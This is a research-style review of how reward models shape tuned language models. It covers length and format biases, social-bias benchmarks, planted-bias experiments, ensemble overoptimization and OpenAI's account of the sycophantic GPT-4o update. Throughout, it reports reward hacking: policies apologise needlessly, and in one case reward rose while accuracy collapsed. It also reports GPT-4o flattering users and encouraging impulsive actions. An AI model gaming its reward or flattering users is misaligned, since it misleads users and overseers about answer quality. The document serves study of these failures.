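A reward model that favours lists and thorough answers may be reflecting what people like. The answers that Chatbot Arena users preferred were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the difference was 36%. Zhang and colleagues found that people, like GPT-4, also favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly, but did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

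The rewritten pairs help show whether people like a feature itself or what usually comes with it. In these pairs, the extra length was mostly padding, and people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. The most likely explanation for the Arena result is that longer answers there tend to contain more of what users want. A reward model that gives higher scores for length or jargon itself has learned the wrong feature from such votes.

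Reward models' preference for lists largely reflects human preference, because people chose the structured version as often as the reward models did. But participants made single comparisons on short questions, so the experiment did not show how they would react to fifty lists in a row, or to bullet points when they asked for advice on a bereavement. Tuning also amplifies a preference exponentially, so a reward model that matches people's average liking for lists can still train a policy to use them almost everywhere, including for the minority of readers and questions that prose would suit better.

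## How social-bias test results change after tuning

Zhang and colleagues traced a preference for bold text from a few hundred training pairs to a tuned model's answers. Studies of social bias usually examine only the reward model or only the tuned model. Some score reward models; Ghazaryan and Dönmez, for example, found that most of them prefer gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Others score tuned models without varying the reward model.

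To test how the choice of reward model affects both social bias and task accuracy, an experiment would need to change only the reward model, hold the policy, prompts and algorithm fixed, and measure both outcomes. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with the general-purpose reward models that developers normally use. The closest experiments either use small specialised graders or deliberately introduce a bias and don't report what happens to accuracy.

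### How BBQ scores a model

BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is a common test of social bias in tuned models. The possible answers to each question are two people and some version of "can't be determined". In an item that Elle reproduces, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene after a bomb went off, and the question is who probably planted it. Nothing in this ambiguous version points to either man, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The disambiguated version adds that the police interviewed both men and the Christian confessed. If a model still names the Muslim, the stereotype has overridden the text. In other disambiguated items, the stereotyped answer is correct.

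BBQ has a separate bias score for each version. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, define them as

$$S_{\mathrm{DIS}} = \frac{n_s - n_a}{n_s + n_a}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{AMB}} = (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{AMB}})\,\frac{n_s - n_a}{n_s + n_a}$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_a$ count the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers to items of that version, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{AMB}}$ is the accuracy on ambiguous items. Neither count includes "can't be determined". Both scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model leans towards stereotypes. On ambiguous items every answer that names someone is wrong, so $1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{AMB}}$ equals $(n_s + n_a)/N$ for $N$ items. The ambiguous score therefore simplifies to $(n_s - n_a)/N$, the surplus of stereotyped answers as a share of all ambiguous items.

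The invented results below, for 1,000 items of each version, show how the score can mislead. Model A learned to recognise when a text gives no answer. Model B learned to answer "can't be determined" in 40% of the cases where it would have given a name, whatever the text says.

| | Before tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ambiguous items | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| Stereotyped errors, ambiguous items | 130 of 200 | 40 of 50 | 78 of 120 |
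| Ambiguous bias score | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy, disambiguated items | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Disambiguated bias score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

After tuning, Model A's ambiguous score falls from 6 to 3 on the percentage scale that many papers use. Users would see far fewer stereotyped answers, but 80% of the model's remaining errors match the stereotype, up from 65%.

Model B also looks less biased on the ambiguous items, but its accuracy on the disambiguated items has fallen sharply because it now often answers "can't be determined" when the text clearly identifies the person. The disambiguated bias score excludes these answers, so it doesn't reflect the drop. A study therefore needs to report accuracy on both kinds of item to show that tuning reduced bias and not just the model's willingness to answer.

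### Two small graders, one policy

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *BiasGRPO*. They used GRPO, with four answers per prompt, to tune Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference tuning. The roughly 21,000 prompts were questions about social groups, the openings of online comments, and ambiguous questions much like BBQ's.

The reward came from a custom grader with only 0.1 billion parameters that scores how free of bias a text is. It was trained on 2,930 sentences from StereoSet, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in sets of four, and a statistical procedure turned these choices into scores between 0 and 1. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues repeated the GRPO run with an existing stereotype grader that other researchers had trained on human annotations.

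In a validation test on 1,000 pieces of text, the custom grader measured bias better than the existing grader. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with a separate measure of attacks on identity groups, compared with 0.38 for the existing grader. The table compares the tuned policies. For BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, each policy writes open-ended text, which a classifier scores for toxicity. The version of TruthfulQA used here consists of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

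| Measure | Before tuning | Existing grader | Custom grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BOLD | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous items | 27.5% | 31.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 38.4% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Tuning with either reward model reduced toxicity, and the better one reduced it more. The choice of reward model made little difference on BBQ and TruthfulQA. The two tuned models' scores differed by about seven of the 2,600 questions on BBQ and ten of the 817 on TruthfulQA, where the existing reward model did better. Reddy and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, so chance could explain both differences.

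Even after tuning, the policy's accuracy on BBQ is below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, which means it names someone without evidence more often than a random guesser would. Reddy and colleagues used only ambiguous items and report only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the remaining errors became more stereotyped, as with model A, or whether the policy began to withhold answers that the text supports, as with model B.

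The number of answers per prompt mattered much more than the choice of grader. With the custom grader held fixed, raising the number from two to eight increased BBQ accuracy from 27.8% to 37.8% and TruthfulQA accuracy from 38.7% to 41.4%. The results also depended on the model being tuned. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again reduced toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. They suspect that the training set had too few BBQ-like questions for Llama to learn from. TruthfulQA accuracy was the same 95.5% for the untuned Llama and all its tuned versions, so it is weak evidence of whether Llama lost any knowledge during tuning.

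Neither grader measures helpfulness, and some of the tuned Phi-2's answers are unhelpful. Given a comment claiming that there was a jihadist in the White House, the model continued with a remark about a friend who used to serve in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues see this as resisting a harmful premise, but it also changes the subject, much like the irrelevant StereoSet sentences that some reward models rank above stereotypes. A multiple-choice test such as TruthfulQA can't detect this kind of damage, because the model only chooses among prewritten answers.

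### Reward models with a planted gender bias

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used larger and more typical reward models and controlled how biased each one was. In its test, a model reads a description of a person and chooses which of two occupations suits them better. Women hold at least 90% of positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so a model that ignores the name matches the stereotype in exactly half of its recommendations.

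The experiment had four steps:

1. The policy ranked the two possible recommendations for 400 prompts. Between 52% and 58% of its choices matched the stereotype, depending on the policy.
2. The researchers flipped each of the other choices towards the stereotype with probability $q$, which they varied from 0 to 1. If 55% of choices match at the start, for example, 73% match at $q = 0.4$.
3. They fine-tuned five public reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on the altered choices.
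4. Each reward model picked the better of two answers to 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the policy on the picks.

The prompts, candidate answers and training settings stayed the same, so differences between the tuned policies came from the reward models. As $q$ rose, policies trained with these reward models made substantially more stereotyped job recommendations. The pattern was similar for all three policies (GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B). Although film recommendations were not part of the training, the policies also became more likely to offer women films that women rate highly and men films that men rate highly.

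Gaebler and colleagues also tried a rubric-based reward, a weighted sum of scores for 89 behaviours derived from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The policy's starting model scored each answer on these behaviours. When they fitted the weights to the altered choices, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed as $q$ rose. One rubric item measures whether the model treats comparable people differently, but none measures which group benefits, so the fitted reward could not directly favour stereotypes.

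That explanation is convincing, but the comparison isn't entirely even. The other reward models were fine-tuned only on the altered choices, which made up just a quarter of the rankings used to fit the rubric's weights. The rest were unaltered rankings from three other tasks, and they may account for some of the rubric's stability.

This experiment is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a policy more biased. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary reward models do so, because the bias was artificial and each setting had a single training run. The selection step is a form of best-of-two, so PPO or GRPO might pass on more of the reward model's bias. The accuracy results that Gaebler and colleagues discuss come from their other experiments, in which they changed the rubric's weights to shift political lean or helpfulness. In those experiments, scores on MMLU and an instruction-following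 test stayed broadly stable.

### How much of a shared bias DPO absorbs

In DPO, the policy learns from labels alone, so it makes no difference whether a biased label came from a person or a reward model. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how much of a known bias the policy learns from the labels. They took answer pairs from UltraFeedback and signed every answer with a first name that suggests a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, and most of them were built to prefer women's names and names common among Black Americans. The reference model used each group of names about equally often.

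The table shows how often each policy signed with a favoured name. BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) is the correction that Ferrara and colleagues propose, and the table uses its simplest version.

| Policy and type of name | Reference model | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Black-coded names | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% |
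| Llama-3.1-8B, Black-coded names | 52% | 99% | 56% |

On pairs that differed only in the name, Black-coded names won about 67% of the votes. After DPO, the model favored them almost every time. A signature is unusually easy to learn because it is independent of the rest of the answer, and the reference model had no prior preference between the names. Stereotypes that depend on an answer's content would probably carry over to the tuned model less consistently.

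BA-DPO adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u + \theta\,(\delta_c - \delta_r)\big)\big]$$

$u$ is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, and $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$ are 1 if the chosen or rejected answer, respectively, has the favoured feature, such as a certain name, and 0 if not. $\theta$ is the annotators' bias, which is learned along with the policy. The policy learns less when an answer with the favoured feature wins, because $\theta$ accounts for part of the vote, and more when such an answer loses. If both answers have the feature or both lack it, the bias term disappears.

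The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. After Ferrara and colleagues deleted the signatures, a separate reward model scored the corrected model's answers about as highly as DPO's. They report no test of factual or mathematical accuracy. The method also requires users to specify which features to correct. When the researchers named only one of the two biased features, the other stayed in the policy.

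The BA-DPO paper also proves that votes alone can't reveal how much of a shared preference is bias. Adding $c$ points to the reward for a feature and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias toward it leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether the feature makes answers better or all the annotators like it for no good reason. In practice, BA-DPO chooses between these explanations by keeping the policy close to the reference model's rate of using the feature. If the reference model already used one group's names 80% of the time, the default method would leave most of that imbalance in place, and the developer would have to choose a target rate to remove it.

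### Opinion training that hardly moves bias tests

Researchers can plant a bias in training data to see what tuning does when the labels consistently favour a group. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this with data that concern social groups only indirectly. They trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They raised the share of examples that followed the first group's answers from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They did this for party, education and religion, and with five sequences of training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The study did not compare reward models.

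Besides BBQ, Liu and colleagues used two bias tests. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs that differ in the group they mention. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral. In DiscrimEval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people, where yes is the favourable outcome. A regression estimates how much a person's age, gender and race change $\log(p_{\mathrm{yes}}/p_{\mathrm{no}})$, and the score is the average size of these effects. A score of 0.05 means a demographic detail typically changes the odds of a yes by about 5%.

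The table compares each base model with the average of its tuned versions when the models answer without reasoning first. The DiscrimEval scores are for prompts that explicitly state the person's demographic details.

| Model | BBQ accuracy | BBQ ambiguous bias | BBQ disambiguated bias | DiscrimEval | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 43.1% | 0.109 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.675 |
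| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 44.2% | 0.153 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 49.2% | 0.246 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 50.1% | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.508 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 43.6% | 0.178 | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.686 |
| OLMo-2-7B, tuned | 43.7% | 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.659 |

After tuning, Llama's ambiguous BBQ score got worse but its CrowS-Pairs score improved, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude that Llama had become more biased or less biased, depending on the test. Qwen improved on both.

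The mix of opinions had little effect on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs scores, although it greatly changed the opinions the models expressed. After SFT on the party questions, Llama's rate of agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the mix. DiscrimEval scores varied with the mix, mostly when nearly all the examples came from one group, but not in a consistent direction. Standard bias tests can therefore miss even an extreme preference from tuning if it concerns a topic the tests don't cover.

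Adding DPO or GRPO after SFT also made little difference. The standard deviation of the bias scores across the five sequences was at most 0.014, while Llama's ambiguous score changed by 0.044 from the base model and Qwen's by 0.065. SFT therefore seems to account for most of the change. Part of that change may be unrelated to social attitudes, because SFT also trained the base models to answer with an option number, which helps on BBQ's multiple-choice questions.

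Accuracy followed the same pattern. SFT alone reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 49.7% to 39.8%, and sequences with further stages scored between 40.4% and 42.4%. Qwen's score stayed between 83% and 84% throughout. The opinion mix had no systematic effect on any of the eight accuracy tests.

### What the reward model adds to earlier bias

The formula for the share of bulleted answers after tuning also applies to stereotypes. Here $p$ is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name someone, and $b$ is the reward model's bonus for them. In logarithms, the formula divides a tuned model's bias between its sources:

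$$\log \frac{p_{\mathrm{after}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{after}}} = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{before}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{before}}} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from pretraining and supervised tuning, and the second from the reward model. If the reference model gives the stereotyped answer 70% of the time, a neutral reward model leaves the share at 70%. At beta 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.02 for the stereotyped answer raises the share to 74%, and a bonus of 0.2 raises it to 95%. A reward model would have to penalise stereotyped answers by about 0.085 to lower the share to 50%.

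In the signature experiment, almost all of the bias came from the labels. The reference model's rate for Black-coded names was 52%, or 0.07 in log-odds, while the tuned Qwen model's was 99%, or about 4.7. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for an ordinary assistant. It would require the reference model's rate and the reward model's scores on the same answers, and it would be complicated by real training runs stopping short of the optimum.

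Older studies suggest that much of the bias in tuned models is present before preference tuning. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports results for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, on Winobias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Sparrow's accuracy was about 36 percentage points higher when the correct answer fitted a gender stereotype, and the gap was roughly the same before and after reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found no significant improvement on CrowS-Pairs after tuning InstructGPT.

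Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the rise came from the model guessing more often instead of declining to answer, and its guesses tended to be stereotyped. A reward model that gives higher scores to helpful-sounding answers could produce this effect even if its scores did not favour any social group.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports a larger change on a different kind of test, which asks a model whether it agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80% after tuning with PPO or DPO, and most of the increase came from the supervised stage. The paper suggests that training on general helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user claims. If so, the test measured sycophancy as much as prejudice.

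Preference tuning may also be a poor way to undo the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Liu, Xu and colleagues started with Llama models that SFT had already pushed towards one party's opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix of opinions brought all of them back to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on a balanced mix changed them little, and the most partisan models returned to equal agreement only when the other party's opinions were a clear majority of the data. Some models trained with GRPO did not reach equal agreement with any mix.

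The reward model probably accounts for much of a tuned model's social bias only when its scores consistently favour one group on the kind of question being tested. When its scores favour a group only weakly or inconsistently, pretraining and supervised tuning are likely to matter more. Replacing a biased reward model with a neutral one would stop preference tuning from adding to the bias, but would leave most of the bias from those earlier stages in place.

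## The risks of relying on one reward model, and what using several can fix

When a policy trains against a single reward model, it can be rewarded for exploiting that model's errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can earn those scores by apologising even when it has made no mistake.

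Neither the training reward nor an evaluation with the same reward model can reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw, but with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. During a run on medical questions, the proxy score used for training and a separate gold score rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

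Using one reward model for several steps of data preparation lets its errors affect the data more than once. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, used ArmoRM both to decide which instructions needed rewriting and to label the resulting preference pairs. Any feature that ArmoRM overrates can therefore affect both which prompts enter the data and which answers win. However, Lee and colleagues measured their results on separate benchmarks and repeated the experiment with another reward model.

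### Reward models that agree until training starts

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent summaries of articles.

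The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs like those in the training data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones ranked pairs correctly 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. As PPO trained the policy, the reward models' rankings of its answers became less similar, especially with a weak KL penalty.

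Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five. The members of a pretraining ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. With best-of-N on Reddit summaries, single reward models of the largest size averaged a win rate of 85.3% over the untuned policy. The fine-tuning ensemble reached 87.3% and the pretraining ensemble 90%.

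The pretraining ensembles also did best with PPO. The researchers scored the tuned policies with a larger T5 reward model, and its scores sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models and often with fine-tuning ensembles, but it happened with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. Neither kind of ensemble helped much on the factual summaries.

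The larger T5 reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used for tuning, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, compare the answers. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more overoptimization than the T5 model's scores, which had understated it.

Even the pretraining ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the tuned policies' answers differed from the preference data. In that data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers were lists. After PPO with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Summaries tuned for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

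The likely explanation is that an ensemble's members disagree mostly about answers near the learned boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The policies and reward models were small by current standards, but this explanation doesn't depend on their size.

### Ways to combine scores

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average when the scores disagree. The invented scores below illustrate the benefit of the cautious rules, with the standard deviation of the three scores as the penalty.

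| Answer | Three reward models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Padded, overrated by all three | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the wrong one higher, while both cautious rules rank the correct one higher. All three rules rank the padded answer highest because the reward models all give it similarly high scores.

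Taking the minimum score can fail because Bradley-Terry training allows each reward model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. If one model's scores run two points lower than the others' on some prompt, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. The constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but differences in scale can. A reward model with a range of 50 points would far outweigh one with a range of 0.1, so developers need to rescale the scores before averaging them.

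All of these rules require every member to score every answer, so running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging takes no more compute to run than a single model, because it averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save compute, in which members share one base model and differ only in their output layers or in small add-on modules called LoRA adapters. The adapters worked better against overoptimization. But members built this way share a pretraining run, and *Helping or Herding?* found that fine-tuned ensembles of this kind were weaker than those whose members were pretrained separately.

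The choice of rule for combining scores seems to matter little. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five graders choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. The policy that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of problems, and at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the test problems. Choosing by the mean score found a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a rule that weighted graders by their error patterns each found one 10.8% of the time, a difference of one problem.

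Using five graders raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single grader (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced how much the graders overrated the chosen answers.

### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose each of $n$ reward models makes errors with variance $s$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has variance $ns + n(n-1)\rho s$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

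$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\delta) = s\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each model's error variance $s$ comes from a part that all the models share, which averaging does not reduce. Averaging five models divides the other half, which is specific to each model, by five. The variance therefore falls to $0.6s$, and adding more models cannot bring it below $0.5s$.

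| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50s | 0.20s | 0.10s | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60s | 0.36s | 0.28s | 0.20s |
| 0.5 | 0.75s | 0.60s | 0.55s | 0.50s |
| 0.8 | 0.90s | 0.84s | 0.82s | 0.80s |

More optimization can cancel the benefit of averaging reward models. At the optimum of the tuning objective, normally distributed errors inflate the score by their variance divided by beta. Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts this inflation by 40%, but lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.06 restores it. For best-of-N, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer's expected inflation is at most $\sqrt{2v \log N}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error if errors are normally distributed. Using five such models instead of one lowers this limit by 23%, but increasing the number of samples from 16 to about 100 raises it back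 to its original value.

Disagreement between reward models measures only the individual part of their errors. In the example with five models, the expected spread of their scores around the mean is $0.4s$, which is the part that averaging removes. A disagreement penalty therefore has no effect on the remaining $0.6s$, most of which is shared. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part can't be detected from the scores alone, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Ferrara and colleagues proved a similar result for votes when all the annotators share a bias.

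A seemingly more optimistic theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that as the number $n$ of averaged reward models grows, the true reward of the optimal tuned policy converges to what a perfect reward model would have produced, with the shortfall shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, that their scores are bounded, and that each answer's average score over that distribution equals its true reward.

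The last assumption rules out shared errors. If all the reward models learn from preference data that overvalues lists, each model's expected score is the true reward plus a bonus for lists. Their average then converges to this inflated score, and the policy converges to one that writes too many lists. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they leave systematic bias to future work. The theorem gives a reason to expect ensembles to reduce random errors, but not the systematic errors that do the most harm in training.

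### How independent public reward models are

An ensemble of public reward models can include different pretraining runs, which helped in *Helping or Herding?*, but many of these models are built on the same few base models, such as Llama and Gemma. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that they are also often trained on the same datasets, such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Shared data can produce shared preferences even when the base models differ. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tülu preference data rated answers from Tülu models higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did.

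Most measurements of shared error concern general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Researchers often report an effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose mean error would have the same variance. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges with the same error rates was less than one.

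In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included newer models and gave several panels the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
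| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, even though they came from three different companies. Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain some of this, because they make every good judge appear to err on the same pairs. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but the effect could be much larger for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

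Adding small open models to the frontier judges more than doubled the effective number, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three best judges overall, but it was the most accurate on a set of 300 safety comparisons, where the frontier judges had little advantage. Independence therefore helps only if the added judges are good enough at the task. Adding a second copy of one judge, trained with a different seed, raised the effective number by only 0.11.

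Afrin and Shihab report an effective number of about 1.5 for ensembles of four graders, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.55. However, they measured errors against another learned grader, and they show that noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true correlation may be lower. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for an ensemble of public reward models, but developers should measure it on their own prompts.

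### GPT-4o and the added feedback signal

Developers also combine reward signals that measure different things, such as correctness and user satisfaction. Adding a signal can make the tuned model worse by reducing the influence of one that was working.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, involving an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

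The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI describes the explanation in its longer account as an early assessment and gives no measurements, so the account does not establish how much of the change came from the ratings.

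Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the user ratings add 0.4. If the ratings get 30% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the answer still loses 0.09 points. If each gets half, the answer gains 0.05 points, and training starts to favour flattery even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The model scored well on fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. It has since called this the wrong decision. It committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

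In the same account, OpenAI says its reinforcement learning uses reward signals from a variety of sources, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the final model, but it doesn't publish the weights or the number of signals.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure with signals that were all valid. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, rewarding a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length equally. A wrong answer with the right format and length could earn two of the three points, while a correct answer that missed both earned one. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while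 accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to keep adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to signals that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This raised accuracy to 60.7%. They describe the failure as a trap that stops the policy from reaching better-balanced answers, but the results for this model fit a simpler explanation, that equal weights were the wrong choice. On an equally weighted average of the three criteria, the policy trained with fixed weights scored 75 and the one trained with adaptive weights scored 67, so the fixed-weight policy did well on its own objective.

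### Checks from outside the training reward

An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share, so developers need other evidence, such as scores for the tuned model from a grader in another family. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used a Qwen judge to train a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the final results, and DeepSeek-V3.2 re-scored a sample to check whether the training reward had reflected Qwen's style more than good care. This is a stricter test than using another judge from the same family, as Raychev and colleagues did in their inconclusive check on creative writing.

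Using a grader from a different model family does not guarantee different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The choice of outside grader can also change the verdict. Afrin and Shihab compared two graders from different families and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An outside grader's approval is therefore weakest as evidence for open-ended chat, where developers have the fewest alternatives to using one.

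Developers who evaluate with a panel of judges should also treat each prompt, rather than each vote, as one observation. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare answers to samples of 100 prompts. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each prompt as one observation.

Early stopping limits the damage by ending training before quality falls. It needs an outside score, since the proxy score in *Rubric Dropout* didn't show that the policy had peaked at step 240. Tracking only average scores may miss the start of the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that disagreement about the highest-scoring answers has more effect on training, and compares the full distributions of scores instead. Stopping early also gives up any later improvement, and it can't remove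 a bias learned in the first few hundred steps.

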